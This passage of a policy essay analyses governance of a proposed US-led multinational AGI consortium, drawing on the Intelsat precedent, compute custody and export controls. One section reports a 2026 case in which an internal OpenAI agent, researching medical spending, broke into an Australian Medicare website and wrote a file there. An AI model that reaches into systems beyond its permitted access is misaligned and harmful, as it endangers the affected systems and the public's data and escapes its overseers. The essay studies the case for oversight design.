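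MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple calculation to argue for a multinational project. They suppose that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If n leaders had to agree, the chance that all of them would want to is 0.2 to the power n, or about 0.16% for four countries. The 20% is illustrative, and multiplying the chances assumes that authoritarian politics in one country does not make it more likely in another. The calculation also assumes that the project could not in practice become autocratic without every country's consent. If the leading state could take control alone, the chance would be 20% again, however many governments had signed the treaty.

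MacAskill's draft treaty would be interim, like the first Intelsat agreement. The members would negotiate a permanent treaty within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. MacAskill and Hadshar favour temporary terms because people will know more after AGI exists and could use AI to help design the institutions. However, the allies might have the least to offer by then, and a set date for renegotiation would help them only if they still had something the leading state needed.

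A rival outside the consortium might help weaker members keep some of their leverage. Ikenberry argues that the United States would have more reason to compromise if weaker states could threaten to form an opposing coalition. Glaser (2019) criticizes the concept of the liberal international order for focusing on relations among members and neglecting relations with outsiders. If the consortium faced a strong Chinese project, it would need its members' chips and money more, but the leading state could also more easily justify acting without waiting for them.

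### The votes in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% together, countries in good standing 10% and later investors 23%, so the United States could settle ordinary decisions alone. For major decisions, the main text that Forethought published requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

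The calculations below, which are not MacAskill's, assume that every share held by a country carries votes, including the 10% for countries in good standing, and that exactly two-thirds of the votes is enough to pass a proposal.

Suppose first that countries buy all the remaining equity, so that all 100 points carry votes. A major decision would need two-thirds of them, or 66⅔. The other members would have only 48, so they could not pass one without the United States. The United States would have 52, which is 14⅔ too few. The other founders have 15 points between them, so if they all supported the United States, the decision would pass by a third of a point.

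Unsold equity and equity held by companies carry no votes. If only the remaining equity counts toward the total, the American share of the vote rises above 52%, as the table shows.

| Who holds the 23 points for later investors | Points that carry votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of them | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies hold 10, countries 13 | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies hold 22, countries 1 | 78 | 66.7% (exactly two-thirds) |
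| Nobody has bought any, or companies hold all of them | 77 | 67.5% |

Under the draft treaty, the United States could therefore make every major decision alone when the project began, and would keep that power until other countries had bought more than one point between them. The draft is unclear about whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership but not of being a non-member in good standing. If that 10% carried no votes, companies would need to hold only 12 points, rather than 22, for the United States to reach two-thirds alone.

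The result changes if the threshold is two-thirds of all equity, including equity without votes. The United States would then always need another 14⅔ percentage points from other holders, and sales to companies would make those votes harder to find. A treaty would have to specify whether the threshold applies to all equity or only to voting equity.

The requirement for six founders makes a much bigger difference. Even with two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need five of the eight junior founders, so any four, such as the four chip-supplying countries, could block a major decision. The junior founders still could not impose anything on the United States, because they would lack the votes. The requirement may have been left out of the draft by mistake, but without it the junior founders could be left with no veto.

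Amendments to the treaty are also major decisions. If the United States had two-thirds of the votes and no founders' requirement applied, it could legally rewrite the treaty, including the rules that protected its allies.

MacAskill recognizes that these concessions are modest, noting that the United States "still controls the vast majority of what happens". He assumes it would not accept less influence than his plan gives it. He also thinks it might refuse to let every founder's leadership shut down the shared data centres. A milder alternative would let each founder own a fraction of the chips and destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

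### The decisions that need wider agreement

The draft treaty from Forethought gives nine examples of major decisions:

- which company to hire to develop AGI
- limits on the principles that the AI is trained to follow, for example to prevent loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- whether to transfer intellectual property to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
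- whether to exclude a willing country from membership
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the consortium's agreements

A supermajority would also have to approve the project's policy for scaling up its models responsibly. Requiring a supermajority for these decisions is sensible, because most of them have large and lasting consequences. But enforcement would also require one, so the United States could always block formal action against itself.

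The list omits five important powers: vetting staff, deciding what information is secret, acting in an emergency, dividing the project's compute, and setting how its engineers may use models internally. "When to deploy a model" might cover internal use, but a manager could easily read it as applying only to outside customers. All five would therefore be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone or leave to managers it trusts.

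The omissions would weaken some of the listed protections. Releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes, but the leading state might not need a release if its own engineers were already using the model. Members could vote on which company to hire and still have little say over its daily work. They could not vote sensibly on deployment if secrecy rules kept the test results from them.

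The draft provides no separate procedure for deciding whether a disputed matter is major. It says that major decisions "include" the nine examples, so there could be others. If an ordinary majority decided whether a matter was major, the United States could classify it as ordinary and then settle it alone.

Requiring a supermajority vote for more decisions would help, but each addition would slow the project. Few governments would want to vote every time an engineer needed more chips or a guard suspected a theft. The allies would have to leave some important powers to managers, and they would need a way to judge which of these powers the leading state was most likely to use.

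### Four tests for a likely channel

Stone's account of informal influence and the omissions from MacAskill's list suggest four tests. They are inferences from theory, and nobody has tried them on an AGI project.

A leading state can act on a decision more easily if it already holds the asset concerned, such as a building, a computer or a personnel file. It can carry out its choice without help, and the other members have to persuade it to stop. If another member holds the asset, that member can refuse to cooperate.

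**Executive discretion.** On Stone's account, informal influence is easier when a manager makes the decision than when the members vote on it.

If a decision cannot wait for a meeting, the members can only review it afterwards. A later review may be enough after a mistaken shutdown, which engineers can reverse, but not after someone has copied the weights.

**Secrecy.** A leading state suffers a political penalty for an override only if the other members find out. In the earlier model, where its stake was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a guaranteed penalty of 85 limited overrides to 15% of periods. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, the expected penalty falls to 42.5, and the state will override the rules in 57.5% of periods.

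The table applies the tests to the five missing powers and, for comparison, to treaty amendment. It assumes that the data centre is in the leading state and that that state's agencies handle security.

| Power | Possession | Executive discretion | Faster than a vote | Hidden by secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Setting secrecy rules | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
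| Acting in an emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Dividing up compute | Yes | Yes | Often | Partly |
| Using models internally | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Amending the treaty | No | No | No | No |

A power can be useful without passing every test. Vetting is slow, for example, but a state that quietly controlled it could spend years influencing who worked on the project. Possession probably matters most, because it determines whether the other members can physically stop an override once they discover it. The tests measure opportunity rather than motive, so a leading state might ignore a power that passed all four if it cared little about the outcome.

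## Management by the leading state's operating company

The operating company would do the project's daily work, so it would hold much of what the other members wanted to control. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organization that gave MacAskill's plan its name. Intelsat's members voted on the major decisions, but an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), managed the system for its first 15 years.

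### How Intelsat came to have an American manager

In the early 1960s the United States had the money and technology to build a satellite communications network alone, but it chose to share one. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Kennedy administration made this choice because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would mostly have served rich countries.

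In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications companies held half the shares and the public held the rest. The President appointed only three of the 15 directors, but the company and the government worked closely together abroad. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* describes a tour of European capitals in early 1964 by COMSAT's two leaders and a Defense Department official. They discussed a satellite system that the company would share with the American government, and showed the Europeans a draft of the interim Intelsat agreement.

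The European governments negotiated as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized that their technology wasn't good enough. In August 1964 they accepted interim agreements that favoured the United States, in return for a promise to negotiate permanent ones later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms the second time. The American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

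### How the votes worked

Intelsat allocated votes by expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico as well as international calls, which increased the American share. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the United States started with 61 of the 100 votes. Forethought gives 60.1%, probably because it transposed two digits.

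Countries that joined later could take at most 17 votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6% (61% × 0.83), though Forethought puts the minimum at 50.5%. Intelsat's governing committee settled ordinary questions by simple majority, so the United States could win those votes alone whenever enough other members attended to make a quorum.

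Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which meant 73.5 votes at the start. These included the type of satellite, the budget, launches, large contracts and COMSAT's fee. If the committee failed to agree within 60 days on certain matters needed for the first global system, the margin fell to 8.5, and 69.5 votes were enough. The table applies both thresholds to the original votes.

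| Supporters | Votes | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after 60 days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 75.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes. The United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, and with their support it could outvote all the European members after two months. The Europeans could still veto decisions on the other listed subjects and on later satellites, but only if they voted together. They had 30.5 votes, and a decision could pass if members with four of those votes joined the United States and its three partners.

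The 60-day rule applied to the early decisions, which mattered most to the American government. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. AT&T had been developing satellites in lower orbits, for which the technology was more mature. Intelsat chose the geostationary design, which probably suited poorer countries too. American preferences therefore did not always conflict with other members' interests, and the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

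### What COMSAT could decide

The treaty named COMSAT as manager, so the committee could not simply hire another company. COMSAT also represented the United States on the committee and cast its 61 votes. On any subject outside the list of fourteen, the other members could not give COMSAT an instruction unless COMSAT voted for it.

COMSAT's duties also gave it control of much of the agenda. It prepared the annual programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, and carried out or arranged the studies behind its recommendations. The other members could block a proposal on a listed subject, but they lacked the votes to adopt their own.

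The committee did have some means of checking COMSAT's work. Any member could demand the information needed to do the job, and members could nominate technicians to help assess designs and specifications. But the committee could appoint a technician only if COMSAT agreed.

The rules for contracts followed a similar pattern, with more supervision as the sums grew:

1. COMSAT normally chose the contractor and signed the contract.
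2. For contracts above $125,000, the committee could set conditions on how COMSAT invited bids.
3. For contracts that it expected to exceed $500,000, COMSAT had to consult the committee before inviting bids. It then evaluated the bids and recommended a winner, and the committee could approve or refuse.

These rules did not cover contracts that COMSAT signed before the treaty opened for signature. Forethought notes that COMSAT had already ordered Intelsat's first satellite by then.

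By 1972 the United States was providing 52% of Intelsat's capital but receiving 92% of its spending. This does not prove that COMSAT favoured American suppliers. The treaty required it to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among the members in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable. American firms had a long lead, helped by NASA research, and might have won most fair competitions. But COMSAT managed the design and judged the bids, so a losing European firm could not easily tell whether the competition had been fair.

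European governments resented the American near-monopoly, and other members complained that COMSAT kept too much research in its own laboratories. Under their pressure, the share of this spending that went to outside contractors rose from 13% in 1968 to 50% by 1972. France and West Germany began a joint satellite programme, Symphonie, partly to improve Europe's position in the coming negotiations. The US government had made such programmes harder in 1965 by restricting technical help for foreign communications satellites, and the Europeans still depended on American rockets to launch their satellites.

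The members had agreed in writing to most of COMSAT's power, but the American government's influence over COMSAT was less visible to them. During preparations for the permanent agreements, for example, one American official recommended instructing COMSAT to vote against a proposal to give the government time to study its effects. Other members might see how the company voted without knowing who had made the decision.

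### The 1973 settlement

The governments had hoped to bring permanent agreements into force by January 1970. Negotiations began in February 1969, but the agreements took effect only in February 1973. The interim rules applied until then, so COMSAT stayed in charge for another three years. American officials wanted to keep COMSAT as manager for the time being, while working towards an international manager. Japan and Australia eventually proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final text.

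| | Interim agreements (1964) | Permanent agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, and always more than half | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |
| Assembly with one vote per country | No | Yes |

The allies gained most of what they wanted, which is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes give up a dominant position peacefully. Forethought argues that the United States was willing to trade long-term influence for speed and control over the early choices. The United States also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and host ground stations, however good its satellites were.

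COMSAT continued to manage Intelsat for ten years after the system achieved its main technical goal, global coverage, in 1969. Because satellites wear out, members who gain control late can still choose the next generation. Members of an AGI project might not get that chance if its first models helped to design much more capable successors.

Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. This should help the allies demand better terms at the start, but it would not help in a later renegotiation if the United States had enough chips or its own factories by then.

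### An American laboratory as manager

The contractor in an American-led consortium would probably be an American AI laboratory. Its staff would choose the training data and experiments, and write the detailed guidance that shapes a model's behaviour. They would choose the safety tests and judge whether an alarming result came from the model or from a badly designed test. They would also decide how much freedom to give the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) used inside the company.

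A board could approve general policies on all these subjects and leave most of the substantive decisions to the company. Suppose the members agreed that a model should refuse to help with cyberattacks. The company's engineers would have to decide what counts as an attack, how reliably the model should refuse, and how many harmless requests it could refuse by mistake. If the leading state wanted a model that was good at finding weaknesses in foreign networks, it could ask the company to change these decisions, and the other members might see only a revised list of research priorities.

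The company would also have to obey the laws of its own country. Under the 1964 treaty, domestic law governed relations between each government and the company representing it. The interim agreements gave neither Intelsat nor COMSAT any explicit exemption from members' laws, according to a paper in *Comsat and Intelsat Miscellaneous Materials, 1968-1969*. Other members could not use the treaty to stop the US government from giving COMSAT a lawful order.

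An American laboratory would be in the same position unless the consortium's treaty changed it. The government could use the tools Bostrom describes for arms manufacturers, such as export rules. Forethought reports that Intelsat struggled to obtain technical information about military satellite systems because of American arms-export rules. An AGI laboratory's contract might likewise require it to send the board a report that American law prohibited it from sending. A treaty could give the consortium's instructions priority, but Congress would probably have to write that into domestic law before the company could rely on it.

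Even without government interference, the board would depend on the company's reports. A right to ask questions, like the one in Intelsat's agreements, is useful only to a member that knows roughly what to ask. In the model by Malis and colleagues, staff show their findings to every member, but a laboratory might brief the US government first, or in more detail. The United States could then prepare its position while its allies were still trying to understand the problem.

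### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

An allied government can be late to learn what an American company's models have done, as Australia was in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Australia would be a founding member in MacAskill's plan, and OpenAI is one of the contractors he mentions.

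Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then found a way into the Medicare site.

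| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that the agent had used | 88 |
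| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI told Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and written a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the Australian government said they had found no evidence of access to patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said three other government websites might have been affected. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

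Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. By the company's account, reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, it discovered the access in August during a wider review of its agents, which it had started partly because of a separate breach in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A consortium's board could have received every report OpenAI wrote in June and July and still not have known about the Medicare breach.

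Once OpenAI knew, it took about another month to tell Australia, and it sent the message to an address the public uses to report security problems. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. A treaty could shorten both delays by setting a deadline for reports and naming an official in each country to receive them. It would do less to shorten the first 54 days, which depended on how well the company monitored its own agents.

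The case is only indirect evidence about a consortium. Australia was not OpenAI's partner and had no seat on a board supervising it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the American government learned earlier or asked for the delay. But the agent was working in an internal evaluation, which a vote on releasing models to outside customers would not have covered.

### Remedies and their costs

The members could employ their own technical staff. Intelsat eventually took over its own management, but the transition lasted six years, and an AGI consortium might not have that long. It would also have to compete with AI laboratories for the few people who have run very large training projects. A smaller staff that checked the company's work would be easier to recruit than one that replaced the company. It would need to read the company's records, run its own tests and send its findings to every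 member at the same time. Unlike Intelsat's technicians, these staff should not need the manager's approval.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, could start sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. These promises are voluntary and do not by themselves entitle allied governments to the evaluators' findings. A consortium could make access a condition of the contract, but it would also have to settle who appoints the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whom they must tell about problems. If they reported only to the company or to Washington, the other members would gain little.

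Evaluators would also need good tools for searching the company's records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. If evaluators could examine a random 1% of all runs, they would have a 1% chance of picking any particular bad one. With 100 bad runs, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Automated searches of the full records would work much better, but they would give more people access to sensitive material and increase the risk of theft.

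Hiring several contractors would let the board compare their reports and make its threats to replace one more believable. But it might waste the main advantage of a joint project. If three companies each trained a model on an equal share of the computing budget, their training runs could be only a third as large as a single company's. The consortium could avoid this by having one company train the model and another test it. If all the contractors were American, however, the same government could give orders to each. A testing company in Japan or Britain would be a better safeguard against American pressure, provided it had full access to the model.

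The members could protect themselves more easily through the contract itself. Choosing the company is a major decision in MacAskill's plan, so the United States could block any attempt to replace a company it liked. If the contract instead ended after two years unless the members renewed it, the United States would need allied votes to keep the company. A dispute over renewal could leave the project without a manager during important work, so the members would need a short extension for emergencies.

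The junior founders could also use the manager's fee to influence the company. Intelsat's members had some leverage of this kind because COMSAT's payment was one of the fourteen decisions that needed wider support. An AGI consortium could withhold part of the fee until the junior founders agreed that the company had reported serious incidents on time. This would probably work better against ordinary delays than against deliberate concealment, since a company that expected enormous profits from AGI, or that faced a legal order to stay silent, might accept the loss.

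### Whether the state would control the company

All this assumes that the leading state could direct the operating company when it wanted to, but the company might be in control instead. It would understand the models better than officials in Washington did, and they too would depend on its reports. Forethought notes that governments developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead AGI development. When Albanese wanted to complain about the Medicare breach, he spoke to Altman. A company could also exploit disagreements among the members by telling each one that the others had asked for what the company itself wanted to do.

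COMSAT also had its own interests. It was a profit-making company, and private shareholders rather than the President chose most of its directors. Its preference for doing research in its own laboratories may have come more from its business plans than from American foreign policy. Some of what the Europeans saw as American control was probably ordinary behaviour for a contractor that wanted to keep its work.

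When the interests of company and government clearly conflicted, though, the government usually got its way. It chose a geostationary system over the kind AT&T had planned, and later agreed to a settlement that ended COMSAT's role as manager. This is fairly strong evidence that a home state can overrule its company on matters it understands and cares about. But Congress had created COMSAT for a public purpose, and a large AI company would have more money, expertise and ability to resist.

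The most likely result is that the company makes most of the technical choices and the state intervenes in a few. This would fit Stone's account of the IMF, in which the United States leaves most decisions to the staff. It would make responsibility hard to assign, because the company could blame its own choices on secret government orders, and the government could present its orders as the company's technical judgment.

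The American government would have its own reasons to support inspections if the company were withholding information from everyone, but it would have reasons to limit what inspectors could see if it were directing the company itself. Before signing the contract, the allies could propose inspectors who report to every member. Whether the company or the government objected would give them some indication of which problem they were likely to face.

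## Custody of compute

The operating company would need working machines to carry out any of its decisions. A state with custody of the data centres could stop the company's work, or use the machines for something else, without winning a vote.

Data centres of this size are hard to move or hide. Belfield estimates that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people. The project would therefore depend on a few very large sites, each relying on its host country for electricity, network connections and police protection.

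### How possession becomes control

Custody can give a state the power to stop work, take over capacity or refuse expansion. Stopping work is the easiest. Police can close a building, and a utility can disconnect it. A Texas law of 2025 requires very large new electricity users, including data centres, to cut consumption when the grid runs short. Engineers with administrator rights, which let them start, stop or change any job on the machines, can halt the work within minutes from another country.

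Administrator rights matter even where the host state is friendly. The International Criminal Court is in the Netherlands, but an American company, Microsoft, ran its email. In May 2025 the court's chief prosecutor lost his email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

Taking over computing capacity requires more cooperation. Soldiers who occupied a data centre would be unable to use its chips until someone with the passwords and the right experience agreed to run it. A state is in the strongest position if the site is on its territory and the operator is subject to its law, because it can order the existing staff to keep running the site for a different purpose.

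Refusing expansion is slower and less visible. A state can hold up chips, spare parts, building permits or grid connections, and give an ordinary administrative reason each time. Some of the damage would come from hardware wearing out. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. But most of the damage would come from growth at other sites. If the American half of a project doubled in size every year while the allied half stayed the same, the allied share would fall from 50% to 33% after one year, 20% after two and 11% after three.

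| Source of control | Stop work | Take capacity over | Refuse expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory and police | Yes | Only with skilled staff | Yes, through permits |
| Electricity and networks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Administrator rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip supply and maintenance | Slowly | No | Yes |
| Legal power to requisition | Yes | Yes | Partly, by claiming new chips first |

### American powers at home

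Inside the United States, the government could redirect computing time without occupying any facilities. Belfield expects it to rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can make companies fill government orders before any others. A cloud company could then run a military job first and delay the consortium's training run. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so the government could do less if they had lapsed.

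Foreign ownership would also expose the consortium to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, this law lets him freeze property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. In MacAskill's plan, holders other than the US government would own up to 48% of the project, so its data centres might well qualify. Freezing them would stop the work but would not by itself let the government use the machines.

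American courts can limit these powers, which helps the allies, but a ruling can take weeks. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. A government that seized the world's largest AI data centres could finish a lot of work in eight weeks.

The consortium could ask for legal immunity. A 1945 American law protects the property of international organizations from search and confiscation if the president recognizes them, but the president can withdraw that immunity. A treaty could make withdrawal unlawful, which would make a seizure more politically damaging, but the other members would still have no police in the United States to enforce the treaty.

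### Export rules and data centres abroad

American control over chips extends abroad. Exporters need licences for many sales of advanced chips, and the controls also cover chips made in other countries with American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and divided countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, partly because allies and the industry had objected. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that licences were still required for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operated.

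The conditions on these licences can put American customers first. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, agreed to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supplies for American customers, and could ship no more than half as many chips to China as to the United States. These terms apply to sales to a rival, but a government facing a shortage could impose similar ones on allies.

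A much wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls how data centres use chips as well as where exporters send them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country.

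The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training cluster has.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre will need American permission if it later starts serving such a customer, even if the chips needed no licence when they arrived. The Bureau can also impose a licence requirement by telling a particular party that a transaction carries an unacceptable risk. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the exporter must assume the worst.

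The United States mostly holds this power in reserve over the eight junior founders in MacAskill's plan. All eight are in the group of countries that American export law treats most favourably. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban American chips in allied data centres. But the Commerce Secretary can add any country to a list of those where advanced chips require a licence, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The first five countries on the list are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with American headquarters are exempt there if the required reports are filed.

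The government can make such changes quickly. It released the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, although public comment stays open until January 2027. Such changes can also catch friendly countries by surprise. Holland & Knight points out that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's two kinds of approval, so those without the other kind face immediate disruption.

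The rule could also let the United States go back on a decision it had supported in the consortium. MacAskill would let countries in good standing, which could include China, buy access to some of the models. For example, the members, including the United States, might vote to serve Chinese companies through a data centre in Germany. If the service used enough computing power, it could still need an American licence. If the American government later changed its mind, it could refuse the licence under ordinary American law, without another vote by the members.

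The government can also apply pressure through maintenance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, the Bureau assured legitimate data-centre operators in its guidance that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of it. Operators needed that assurance because American export law can restrict servicing as well as sales.

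### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the closest existing arrangement to an allied data centre built on American terms. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help operate. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that access to chips depended on the UAE committing to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The UAE was therefore paying for computing capacity in both countries, while the United States could still cut off its supply of chips.

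The terms improved in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into the same favoured group as the junior founders. But the UAE did not get the same treatment for AI chips. These still required a licence, with exceptions for the Emirati government and a list of approved companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The list included eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, one of MacAskill's possible contractors.

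G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for only 270 days. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027. After that, the companies must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Becoming U.S. companies would presumably bring them more fully under American law. The UAE could then keep its chips, but it would give up some control over the companies that use them.

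The UAE's experience is good evidence that a rich country will accept a revocable supply of chips when it has no better source. It is weaker evidence about Japan or the Netherlands, which are closer allies of the United States and supply things that its chip industry needs. They could probably get permanent approval written into a treaty, but the UAE's experience suggests that their supply would be revocable by default if they didn't ask.

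### How launch conditions limited Symphonie

The United States has used a supply bottleneck against close allies before. France and West Germany planned to launch Symphonie, their joint satellite project, on a European rocket. When that rocket failed, they had to ask the United States for a launch. It agreed on condition that they use the satellites for experiments and not for a commercial service, which would have competed with Intelsat. American rockets launched the two satellites in 1974 and 1975.

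France and West Germany paid for, owned and operated Symphonie, but the United States could still decide what they used it for because it controlled an essential step. This resembles the November 2026 rule, under which a foreign company can own a data centre and still need permission to serve some of its customers.

Symphonie also shows how such conditions can backfire. The American condition strengthened the French case for an independent European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. France had wanted its own launcher anyway, so the condition was only one cause, but it gave other European governments a concrete reason to help pay for Ariane.

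AI chips would be harder to replace than a rocket, and five years might be too long to wait for a replacement. An allied government that expected AGI within two or three years would have little use for a chip industry that took ten years to mature.

### What the leader keeps after a split

Forethought gives two reasons for keeping half of the consortium's compute in the United States. Doing so would make the plan more attractive to the United States, and electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there than in most of the other founding countries. The draft treaty requires 50% of compute to be on American territory and 50% on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Since the United States is itself a founding member, this wording does not clearly reserve the second half for the allies. The treaty should require that half to be outside the United States.

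Even with that correction, an equal split of the project would favor the United States if the project broke up, because it would keep its half and could also draw on its domestic industry. Abecassis and colleagues put American compute in 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, against 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. The G7 is not the same group as MacAskill's founders, so the ratio only roughly indicates the imbalance.

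Let P be the project's total capacity, D the American capacity outside it, and A the allies' capacity outside it. After a split along national lines, the United States would have P/2 + D and the allies P/2 + A. The table sets D at 100 units and A at 7, which is close to the ratio above.

| Project's capacity (P) | United States after the split | Allies after the split | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
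| 20 | 110 | 17 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 150 | 57 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 300 | 250 | 157 | 1.6 to 1 |

In the middle case, the United States would have more compute after the split than the whole consortium had before it. If the joint training run had two months left, the allies would need about three and a half months to finish it on their own machines. The United States could in theory finish in 40 days. In practice it would take longer, because companies would resist giving up all their machines, and chips scattered across many sites are hard to use for a single training run. To continue the run, each side would need a copy of the partly trained weights.

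The allies come close to equality with the United States in compute only if the project is much larger than the rest of the American industry. The much larger training runs that MacAskill wants would therefore help them, provided that they get half of the new machines. European governments are also planning their own "gigafactories". Abecassis and colleagues count five, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, though these would depend on the same foreign suppliers.

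A rule that compute be split equally could also put pressure on the allies. If they could not get enough chips or electricity for their half, the whole project could not grow without breaking the treaty. The United States could then propose a temporary waiver to let work continue at home, and members worried about a Chinese project would find it hard to refuse.

The allied half would be a much weaker safeguard if American companies ran it. The project might well hire them, since they have the most experience with very large clusters. Abecassis and colleagues advise their own partnership to minimize its use of foreign-owned compute and of compute in non-member countries, and warn that renting creates vulnerabilities over time. The same advice would suit the junior founders. They would need their own administrators, a stock of spare parts, and software that kept working without authorization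 from an American server.

### Jurisdiction on the International Space Station

The partners in the International Space Station share machinery but have separate jurisdictions. Under their 1998 agreement, each partner registers the parts it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens on board. European law applies in the Columbus laboratory and Japanese law in Kibo, although both modules are attached to the American part of the station.

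Both laboratories depend on the American part for electricity, cooling and most communications. In return for these services and for transport, Europe and Japan each kept 51% of the use of their own laboratory and gave up the rest, mostly to NASA. The partners have respected these legal rights for decades, but neither laboratory could operate without American support.

Russia had a stronger position because it and the United States depended on each other. The Russian part of the station supplied most of the thrust that kept it in orbit, while the American part supplied some of the Russian part's electricity. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of its space agency suggested that the station might fall without Russian help. The partners kept operating the station together. That June, an American cargo craft raised the station's orbit, which gave NASA a first step toward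 an alternative to Russian thrust.

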